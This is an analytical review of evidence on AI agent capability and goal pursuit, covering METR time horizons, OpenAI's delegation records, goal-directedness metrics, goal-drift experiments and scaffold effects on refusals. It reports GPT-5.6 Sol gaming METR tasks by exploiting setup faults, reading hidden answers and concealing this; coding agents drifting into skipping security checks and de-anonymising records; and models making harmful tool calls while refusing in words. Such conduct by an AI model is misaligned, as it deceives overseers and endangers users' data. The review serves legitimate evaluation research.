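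METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, slightly slower than the January estimate for the period since 2024, but the tasks and models are different, so it is not evidence of a slowdown. The working week is also a rounded press figure, and the interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, so it is safer to treat the week as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

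Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. How much this counts against the models depends partly on how many human designs the same staff would accept. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

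The way models are trained may help explain the contrast with coding. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply when success is hard to define. A scaffold's checks and retries are also harder to apply to such tasks.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A time horizon also depends on what METR counts as success. In 2026, METR recorded a higher rate of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other publicly tested model. The Decoder reports that the agent exploited faults in the test setup, found answers it was not meant to see and tried to hide what it had done.

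The model's horizon is 11.3 hours if a run like this counts as a failure, over 270 hours (nearly seven 40-hour weeks) if it counts as a success, and somewhere in between if it is left out. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a reliable measure of what the model can do.

The range is so wide partly because the suite has only five tasks of 16 hours or more. If an agent appears to pass most of those, the curve crosses 50% beyond the data, so a figure of 270 hours is almost entirely extrapolation, and reclassifying a few runs can change it a lot.

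None of the three ways to score a run in which the agent cheated isolates capability either. Counting the run as a failure can understate the agent's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the agent with work it did not do. Excluding it avoids both errors but may change the mix of tasks, because an agent might cheat more often on hard ones. METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far above the best existing models and would not make fully automated AI research possible.

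For goal pursuit, the failures matter more than the horizon. If the goal is to solve the task as its designers intended, a run in which the agent cheats is a failure, even if the agent uses considerable skill. The low horizon value therefore reflects both the limits of the agent's ability and its tendency to pursue a different goal.

### Records of real work at OpenAI and Google

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences: a program scores the result, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks penalize a single mistake. Records of what employees ask agents to do avoid most of these problems, but they are much less controlled.

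OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) analysed requests that the company's researchers made to coding agents between January and July. An AI system classified whether each request succeeded. OpenAI excluded cases with an uncertain outcome and grouped requests by its estimate of how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the last six months involved at least one human intervention.

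The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives rates for work that agents completed on their own. Between March and October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

These averages conceal large differences between kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
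| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the November post. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

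Because success rates vary so much between kinds of work, the average depends on what researchers delegate. If 30% of requests were for monitoring and 70% for inference code, agents would succeed on 41% overall at the rates in the table. If the proportions were reversed, they would succeed on 63%, without having improved at either kind of work. Such shifts may have affected the recorded average. The September post reported especially notable growth in monitoring and technical help, which agents do well, but also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would lower the average. OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may account for part of the trend.

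OpenAI's researchers also saw a gap in judgement between people and agents. They credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but some who worked on pretraining said they had developed solutions jointly with Codex, and one said an agent had suggested important ideas.

Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but it covers only one period, so it shows no trend. It matters here mainly because it adds a second set of real requests as evidence for an argument that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work.

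### Are real horizons only minutes long?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates from both companies' charts that the horizon at 80% success is about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for requests that may have been ambiguous or impossible and for agents' tools that may have failed.

Naam compares these with what METR's benchmark would predict for current models. He uses a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The predicted horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its recorded horizon, and six hours for Google, 41 times its recorded horizon. *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, overestimates real horizons by a factor of more than 100. Naam argues that these gaps are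 growing, and that people who forecast imminent superintelligence should use the companies' records instead.

OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. The table below comes from fitting the kind of curve METR uses through two points for each month. Each point represents a range of task lengths, placed at the geometric mean of the range's endpoints (about 2 h 50 min and 5 h 40 min).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
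|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last value matches Naam's, but partly by luck, because this calculation makes no adjustment and extends the curve far below the shortest tasks it uses. On the same record, the 50% horizon is more than two hours, so "minutes" comes from reading a flat curve at 80%. Opus 4.5 similarly had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's own tasks. The reported 50% horizon for GPT-6 Astra, a 40-hour working week, is still about 18 times as long as the 50% horizon on this record.

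The choice between the 50% and 80% readings matters more for the trend. At 80%, the implied horizon barely grew between March and October, as Naam says, but at 50% it doubled about every five months, only a little more slowly than METR's. Two data points per month are too few to show which reading is more accurate, but the claim that progress on real work is falling far behind progress on timed tests depends on the 80% reading.

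A large part of the remaining gap may come from how each side measures human time. METR's testers are new to each task, and METR says its task lengths probably overestimate how long an expert would need. Naam cites an estimate that someone who knows the field could be as much as ten times faster. If the full tenfold difference applied, his gaps of 33 and 41 would shrink to about 3 and 4, or six to seven months of progress at METR's latest doubling time. But ten is the top of the estimated range, and OpenAI's times are also estimates. Witkin also objects that METR's sample of testers is small and biased. Slow testers would inflate every horizon but not change the doubling time if they were equally slow on short and long tasks.

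The tasks differ as well. METR repairs or discards faulty ones, and in its January revision it updated 53 and removed 15. A researcher's request may be vague, depend on last week's conversation or involve an unreliable internal tool. Naam tries to adjust for some of this. However, researchers can choose not to delegate work they expect an agent to fail, while METR's agents must attempt every task in the suite.

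METR and OpenAI also define success differently. METR's agents have to satisfy a scoring program, and METR has found that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. OpenAI's stricter figures count only work done without help. Researchers might lower that rate by stepping in to save time or change direction when the agent would have finished anyway. Counting work that appears finished but contains mistakes could raise it, and TechRadar reports that apparently finished work can need substantial correction.

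Naam is right that a week-long horizon on METR's tasks does not mean a laboratory can hand over a week of research and expect a usable result. But it does not follow that the charts are wrong, which is his stronger claim. They measure how agents do on clearly specified work that requires little background, and he concedes that they may be "narrowly correct" about that. The company records are closer to ordinary use, but they reflect how people delegate as well as what agents can do.

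### How much of the rise comes from the model

METR's chart shows a rising trend but not what improved, because each point is a different model in a scaffold that METR chose for it. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus says he thinks much of the recent gain probably came from code interpreters, verification and harnesses rather than from larger models alone.

In January, METR moved its agents from Vivaria, a system it had built, to Inspect, a framework developed by the UK AI Security Institute. To check the effect of the change, it ran five models in both systems on the original tasks.

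| Model | 50% horizon in Vivaria | 50% horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates in Vivaria, which METR took as reasonable evidence that these models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. The largest ratio between the two columns is about 1.5. When METR ran three of the models on the new suite, the differences were very small. In a separate comparison, METR found no clear advantage for the Claude Code and Codex scaffolds.

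By contrast, the horizon grew about 89-fold between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. The older models also had a scaffold with tools, so access to tools cannot explain most of that increase. The better explanation on METR's tasks is that newer models use a fairly simple scaffold much more effectively.

Both columns of the comparison include a scaffold, so it does not show that the models could do the work alone. METR tested general-purpose scaffolds, and a specialised one might make more difference. The comparison is also difficult for the earliest models on the chart, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because the scaffold would need significant changes before they could call its tools.

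The model's contribution partly overlaps with the scaffold's because developers now train models to work in a loop. METR's comparison includes the resulting behavior in the model's contribution, even though the model can use it only inside a scaffold.

OpenAI's record is weaker evidence of how much the model contributed, because several things changed at once. The median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices, rose from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October, and by mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. Researchers may also have become better at writing requests and choosing what to delegate, while OpenAI updated its models and tools. The rise from 23% to 46% is for the whole system of models, tools and researchers. Isolating the model's contribution would require an experiment in which the March and October models each attempted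 the same requests in both months' scaffolds.

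## Experiments that measure goal pursuit

An agent that fails a task may be unable to do it, or may have the ability and not use it. Pass rates and time horizons don't distinguish between these cases. To measure goal pursuit, researchers also need to estimate what the agent could have achieved and compare that with what it did.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They calculate it as

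$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{A - B}{C - B}.$$

Here $A$ is the agent's average score on the task, $B$ is the average score from choosing actions at random, and $C$ is the best average score that an agent with the same capabilities could reach. A value of 1 means the agent does as well as its capabilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A value above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated the agent's capabilities.

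### Measuring blocks before stacking them

In one of their tasks, the agent gets three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the readings have a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. If two blocks are 10 and 9 cm high, measuring each once puts them in the wrong order about 23% of the time. Averaging ten readings of each cuts this to about 1%.

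Everitt and colleagues tested how well a model can measure by giving it a separate task in which it only had to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated an agent that makes the same errors and always stacks the two blocks with the highest estimates. They used the simulated agent's average score as their estimate of what the model could achieve.

Suppose two invented models build towers from two of four blocks, which are 10, 9, 8 and 7 cm high. A random pair averages 17 cm and the best pair is 19 cm. Model A measures well, and its simulated towers average 18.9 cm, but its real ones average 18.5 cm, so its goal-directedness is (18.5 − 17)/(18.9 − 17) = 0.79. Model B measures badly, and its simulated and real towers both average 18.3 cm, so its score is 1. Model A scores lower despite building taller towers because it uses less of its ability.

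In early 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on this task and three others. In the first, the agent decided how to divide blocks of known height into two towers of nearly equal height. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while the software sometimes replaced its actions with random ones or inserted irrelevant text. In the third, it had to measure the blocks as well.

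Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro came closest to full goal-directedness. Of these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still seemed to fall slightly short on tasks that involved measuring, though this could be due to chance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower on goal-directedness because they were nearly perfect at building the towers they were told to build, but no better than the other models when they also had to work out which towers to build.

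Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more. A long context can make a model less accurate, so Everitt and colleagues also had the Gemini models do the subtasks one at a time in a single context. The models generally did better this way than when they received the whole task at once, so context length was not the main problem.

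The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is partly a stable property of the model. Encouragement changed goal-directedness only somewhat. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than its ability to measure blocks allowed. Everitt and colleagues report this comparison only for that model and the two-block tower.

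A low score does not show why an agent did less than it could. Developers may have trained the models to keep replies short or finish quickly, which would discourage an agent from measuring a block ten times. The method also assumes that a model uses its full ability on the short subtasks. If it doesn't, the estimate of its capability is too low, which makes its goal-directedness look too high.

### Reading a map from the model's activations

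An agent can also fail because it has misread its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this by examining the model's internals as well as its actions. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move toward a goal one square at a time on grids ranging from 7×7 to 15×15. The model received the whole grid as text at every step.

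The share of moves that lay on a shortest route fell as the grids became larger and gained more walls. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The agent was therefore not just following a habit such as moving right, which would have worked on only some versions of a grid.

In experiments by Arghal and colleagues, the agent responded to objects that only looked relevant. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the useless key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were toward the key. In a grid with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key on one of them 67% of the time, while an agent with no preference between the routes would do so about half the time. The researchers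 suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of games in its training data.

The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the model's internal state from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Each probe took the activations and the coordinates of a square and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The best probes were right about 70–75% of the time. On average, they placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but they were poor at locating walls.

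Arghal and colleagues then compared the agent's moves with the best moves on these blurred maps. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Many failures may therefore be due to a mistaken picture of the grid rather than weak pursuit of the goal. Some of these matches may be luck, however, because two of the four moves on an open grid often lead toward the goal, so a wrong move can be right on an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the agent's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the decoded one.

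Other probes used the model's activations to predict the agent's coming moves. A probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned in writing and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Predictions of five or more moves in a row were rarely right, but they were right more often with activations from before the reasoning. Reasoning seems to make the next move easier to predict from the activations, but the longer plan harder.

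These results don't prove that the model uses the map to choose its moves. When Arghal and colleagues altered activations to shift the position of the agent or the goal on this map, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. The study also covers only one model on a simple task.

### Does goal-directedness depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their main example, a mouse in a maze runs to a piece of cheese. Its goal might be that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and each description fits its behavior. A researcher has to choose one before measuring anything, so the result partly reflects that choice.

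They also doubt that looking inside the system would settle the matter, because different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights, but it did no better than chance.

A measure of goal pursuit can be useful without revealing what an agent really wants. Everitt and colleagues set the goal themselves and test how much of its measured ability the agent uses to pursue it. Researchers can check whether the agent built a taller tower without interpreting its behavior. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this use, provided that researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. They also accept that controlling for capability could in theory solve some of the problems they raise, such as the case of a stone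 that fails to reach the cheese because it cannot move.

Their experiment with small networks is weaker evidence against the work on grids, because it compared the weights of many separately trained networks, whereas Arghal and colleagues used probes to read the activations of one model as it worked. But those probes detect only what researchers train them to detect, in this case positions and moves.

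The objection is stronger when a goal is loosely worded. If a fund manager is told to maximise profits and shareholders write to complain about pollution, a manager who heeds them could be abandoning the goal or interpreting it sensibly. Experiments on whether agents keep to their goals over time face this problem.

### Drift in a simulated investment fund

Goal drift occurs when an agent's behaviour moves away from its assigned goal during a run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by having a model manage a simulated investment fund, with each step covering one quarter of trading. The agent's goal, set in the system prompt, was either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. No stock served both goals.

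In the simplest version, the agent traded for 30 quarters while it received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no direct instruction to change its goal. Arike and colleagues compared the share of available money that the agent invested in stocks that fit its assigned goal with the share in a run without pressure. If the share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the drift score was 0.2.

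In a harder version, Arike and colleagues prompted the agent to pursue profit first, as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, and to switch to that goal once the fund reached a certain size. The first phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. They then scored the next ten quarters for two kinds of drift: buying the wrong stocks, and failing to sell those left over from the first phase.

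| Model | Pressure for 30 quarters, plain prompt, profit goal | Switching back to the emissions goal, explicit prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 0.9 | No drift in its purchases in 240 runs, and only slight failure to sell |
| GPT-4o | Above 0.9 | Substantial drift, increasing with the length of the first phase |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | Almost no wrong purchases without added pressure, but increasing failure to sell |
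| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | Substantial drift after only 16 quarters |

With the emissions goal and a plain prompt, scores under pressure were lower, from 0.25 to 0.37. The explicit prompt told the agent that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal completely. This instruction significantly reduced drift in all four models and nearly eliminated it in the 30-quarter runs. The two stronger models responded most. They may therefore have scored high with the plain prompt because they considered stakeholders' complaints when nothing told them not to, rather than because they could not keep to a goal.

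The explicit prompt was not enough to prevent drift when the agent had to switch goals. To find the cause, Arike and colleagues altered the first phase. Most drift scores fell substantially when they replaced it with one long message of a single repeated token, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless text, drift increased with the number of such replies. They concluded that models tend to continue the pattern of behaviour in their context. This evidence is suggestive at best, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant, and an agent that copies nonsense has lost the ability to trade rather than adopted another goal.

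### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with newer models and an explicit prompt. All of them stayed on the profit goal for 30 quarters with only minor fluctuations. GPT-4o mini still drifted. The score in this study was

$$D_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{S_t - M_t}{T_t},$$

where $S_t$ is the money in stocks that fit the goal, $M_t$ is the money in stocks that don't, and $T_t$ is the total budget. If the agent has invested everything, $D_t$ is just the share in the wrong stocks. An agent that sells them can return to zero.

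Menon and colleagues then had the newer models continue, for ten more quarters, the record of a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. They also tried a longer record, in which GPT-4o mini had spent 32 quarters on a temporary emissions goal and then ten quarters in which it should have pursued profit. In a third test, each model continued its own earlier run after the researchers had reversed the goal in the system prompt.

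| Model | After GPT-4o mini's 30 quarters | After the longer record | After its own goal was reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to the assigned goal | Consistently reached zero drift | Switched |
| GPT-5 mini | Returned to the assigned goal | Did not consistently reach zero | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually identified the goal but pursued it imperfectly | Did not consistently reach zero | Usually switched |
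| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Usually identified the goal but pursued it imperfectly | Did not consistently reach zero | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | Continued the drift | Did not consistently reach zero | Switched |
| Qwen3-235B | Continued the drift | Did not consistently reach zero | Did not switch |

After the longer record, most models correctly identified the profit goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but kept the old stocks. Part of the drift was therefore a failure to undo earlier decisions. The prompt's wording also contributed, since GPT-5 mini did not fully return to the goal until the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held. That clarification made little difference to most other models.

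How reliably a model followed the system prompt did not predict how well it resisted drift. When a user message openly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, even though it was among the worst at resisting inherited drift. The Gemini models usually followed the user.

Menon and colleagues also tested the models in a simulated emergency room, where they were assigned to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones but pressured to treat the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure. The task was simpler, and reordering a queue may be easier than selling a portfolio. Inherited drift is a real weakness, but these results do not show how common it is in ordinary work. The 30-quarter test used a single recorded run, and its results varied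 a lot between repeats.

### Drift in coding agents

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic setting in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. An agent in the OpenCode scaffold completed 12 programming requests in a row, in random order, under a rule that OpenCode placed in the system prompt. The rule required the agent to pass on user records without anonymising them, to write test passwords into the code, or to skip a repeated security check for speed. The code included comments with arguments against the rule. Saebo and colleagues also tested the opposite rules, and ran every version without the comments, ten times for each model.

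GPT-5 mini drifted most. It almost never broke the rule against anonymising without comments, but broke it nearly every time with them. When comments opposed the rule to skip the security check, it followed the rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth request. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke a rule without comments, but drifted under pressure toward privacy in one test and security in another. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted little toward privacy or security. Its clearest drift was away from privacy, when comments led it to stop anonymising records.

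The direction of drift probably reflects values that the models acquired in training, but the increase in drift over the run is a separate finding. The rule stayed in the system prompt throughout, so the scaffold did not cause the drift by dropping it. However, the agents met more hostile comments as the run went on, so drift may have increased because they had read more arguments rather than because the run had gone on longer.

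Saebo and colleagues think some of the broken rules may have been failures of ability rather than drift. When there were no comments, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly left out the required passwords, but a second model that read the records found no sign that they had planned to. Some of the comments were also hard to dismiss as distractions. According to one, outside auditors had found a critical privacy violation and the practice had to stop immediately. A human programmer who read that might also have reasonably stopped, or at least asked about it.

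### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent that has drifted might pursue the wrong goal steadily or behave differently every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by running a model at least 30 times on most questions and dividing its error:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

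Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ from one another. On SWE-bench, a result is a list of the software tests that the agent's code passes. If the code passes a test with probability $p$, the error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so incoherence, which is the variance divided by the error, is $p$. Over many equally weighted tests, incoherence is the chance that a new run would pass a test the agent has just failed.

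Incoherence increased with the length of reasoning or the number of actions for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. Longer runs are usually attempts at harder problems, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same problem. The longer half of these runs were more incoherent but about as accurate. Model size had no consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones.

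Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics on the forum LessWrong dispute this. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that their paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. Another post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the measurements but argues that they combine at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

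The SWE-bench formula supports the first objection. An agent that fails the same test ten times in unrelated ways has an incoherence of zero, because the formula records only that it failed each time. Consistent failure is also not evidence of a wrong goal, since the agent may lack the necessary knowledge. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues more broadly that the experiments do not establish the conclusion, because something unrelated to the models could explain the same results.

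The measurements show that another attempt might avoid many failures on long tasks. They provide less evidence about goals, because Hägele and colleagues chose tasks on which they thought the models' training objective matched the intended one, and none of the tasks pushed the agent toward another goal. Under such pressure, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule to skip the security check in every run by the ninth request.

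### Which scaffold measures reduce drift

Stating the goal more explicitly is the best-supported way to reduce goal drift. It reduced drift in all four models that Arike and colleagues tested when outside pressure was the only difficulty, but it did not reliably help agents change course after a long period of doing something else. The statement should specify what to ignore and what the goal covers, including the results of earlier work.

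Neither Arike and colleagues nor Menon and colleagues tested whether repeating the goal partway through a run reduces drift. The goal was already in the context at every step, and a long stretch of filler before the test caused little drift. A reminder may therefore add little unless the scaffold has dropped the goal while summarising the context or the reminder states the goal more explicitly.

Controlling what history an agent receives is a more promising way to address inherited drift, since the same models that resisted direct pressure drifted after reading another agent's record. A scaffold could start a new context with the goal and the current state of the work instead of the full record. It would also have to list decisions that still need reversing, because past errors would remain in the portfolio even after the record of them was removed. Menon and colleagues recommend monitoring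 contexts closely when several agents share a task, but they did not test starting a new context this way.

A scaffold can also check the state of the work directly. In the simulated fund, a few lines of code could calculate how much money was in the wrong stocks and send the agent back to sell them. This would address the most common failure in Menon and colleagues' longer test, which was that models knew the goal but left old investments in place. Such a check requires a goal that a program can verify, and these studies did not include one.

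Models can also fail to use abilities they have, and breaking a task into steps helps with this problem. The Gemini models did better when Everitt and colleagues asked for one block's height at a time, and a scaffold could make these separate requests automatically.

Combining several answers mainly reduces inconsistency. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change. If most copies of an agent have inherited the same drift, a vote among them will usually favour it.

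## Experiments on whether a scaffold can override a model's defaults

The agents that drifted in the fund and coding experiments began with goals their models were willing to pursue. An assigned goal can also conflict with the model's training from the start, as it did when ChaosGPT's helper refused to research weapons. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that a language agent's goals are the ones its designers specify in ordinary language and store where people can read them. They think this eases three problems in getting AI to do what people intend: developers may reward the wrong thing in training, a system may learn a goal that matches the intended one only in training, and a learned goal is hard to read from a neural network. A written goal seems to avoid all three. Their argument requires only that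 agents behave as if they had beliefs and desires.

Critics reply that a written goal has an effect only through a trained model, which interprets the text and weighs it against everything else it learned. When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also posted their argument on the Alignment Forum, a reader asked why they had not discussed attacks on the underlying model. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had worried about such attacks in a similar scheme and proposed defences that would take substantial resources.

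The two positions predict different results when the prompt conflicts with the model's training. If the written goal determines an agent's behavior, the agent should pursue that goal even when its model would normally refuse, and agents with the same written goal should behave alike whichever model they use. If the model determines the behavior, some models should obey and others should refuse when given the same text in the same scaffold.

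A scaffold can also change behaviour without settling this dispute. It replaces a default when an instruction leads the model to act differently even though the model has all the relevant facts. It bypasses a default when it hides the facts that would have triggered it, for example by giving a helper one innocent-looking piece of a harmful job. It amplifies a default when it strengthens a tendency the model already has from training, as when a helpful model in charge of a shop gives away too many discounts.

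### Refusals in chat and with tools

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) tested 15 models on openly malicious tasks, such as ordering a forged passport, in a simple loop with simulated tools. Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the tasks, GPT-4o 48.9%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.2% and Llama 3.1 405B 88.3%. The loop and the written goals were nearly the same for all the models, so differences between the models must account for most of this range. Refusal rates also varied widely among web-browsing agents in *SafeArena* (2025), where Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6% of harmful tasks and Qwen-2-VL-72B refused hardly any.

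Prompts changed the refusal rates too. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried adding ReAct instructions, and separately a basic instruction to refuse harmful requests.

| Model | Refusals, standard prompt | With ReAct instructions | With an instruction to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 61.7% | 82.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 93.2% | 95.1% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 10.6% | 32.7% |

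ReAct strengthened the default in these models, perhaps because writing a thought before each action helped them identify what the task involved. The three models ranked in the same order by refusal rate under every prompt. Mistral Large 2 refused less often with an explicit instruction to refuse than GPT-4o did without one.

If an agent rarely refuses harmful requests, tools may have weakened the model's default, or the model may refuse just as rarely in chat. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared five open-weight models' behaviour with and without tools. They wrote 384 matched sets of harmful prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, and posed each request both in plain chat and with tools that could, for example, place trades or change grades. A program marked a tool call as unsafe if, for instance, it requested protected data or lacked a required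 authorisation.

In the table below, the last column follows from the rates that Gupta and colleagues published.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool calls on requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool calls on requests not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

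Refusals in chat carried over only partly to tool use. Requests that Llama and Gemma refused in chat led to unsafe tool calls about half as often as other harmful requests did, but for Qwen a refusal in chat made little difference. Command R's rates were low partly because it used tools less often in general, calling one on only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

The prompts with tools named specific tools and the chat prompts did not, so the wording may account for some of the gap. But the scaffold hid nothing from the models, and the ordinary tool prompts contained no instruction to disregard their training. The models had learned the default mainly for written answers, and it seems not to have extended fully to their actions.

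To look for a cause inside the models, Gupta and colleagues found the direction in each model's activations that separated harmful from benign chat requests. In four of the five models, activation along this direction was weaker when tools were present, and weaker activation predicted unsafe tool calls in all five. Restoring the activation to its chat level stopped 13% to 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then made no call at all. The weaker activation therefore explains only some of the unsafe calls.

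A model can refuse in writing and still make a harmful tool call in the same turn. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of the harmful tool calls that went ahead came with a genuine written refusal. A scaffold that checks only the model's words would miss these, so it has to check the call itself. The same study included a small pilot, with one training run each, in which further training on plain written refusals reduced harmful calls for three combinations of model and training recipe, but the recipe did not work cleanly on every model.

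*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues showing that a model that learns to cheat in training can become misaligned more broadly. In that study, safety training with human feedback did not prevent this misalignment when the model moved from chat to agentic settings.

### Safety benchmarks with and without a scaffold

Models have other defaults besides refusal, such as avoiding stereotypes or agreeing with the user. Gringras tested whether scaffolds change them, using four sets of questions. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. The third set combines XSTest and OR-Bench to test whether a model refuses dangerous requests without refusing safe ones that sound dangerous. In the fourth set, a user states their background and opinions and asks for the model's view, and the safe answer is the one that does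 not simply agree.

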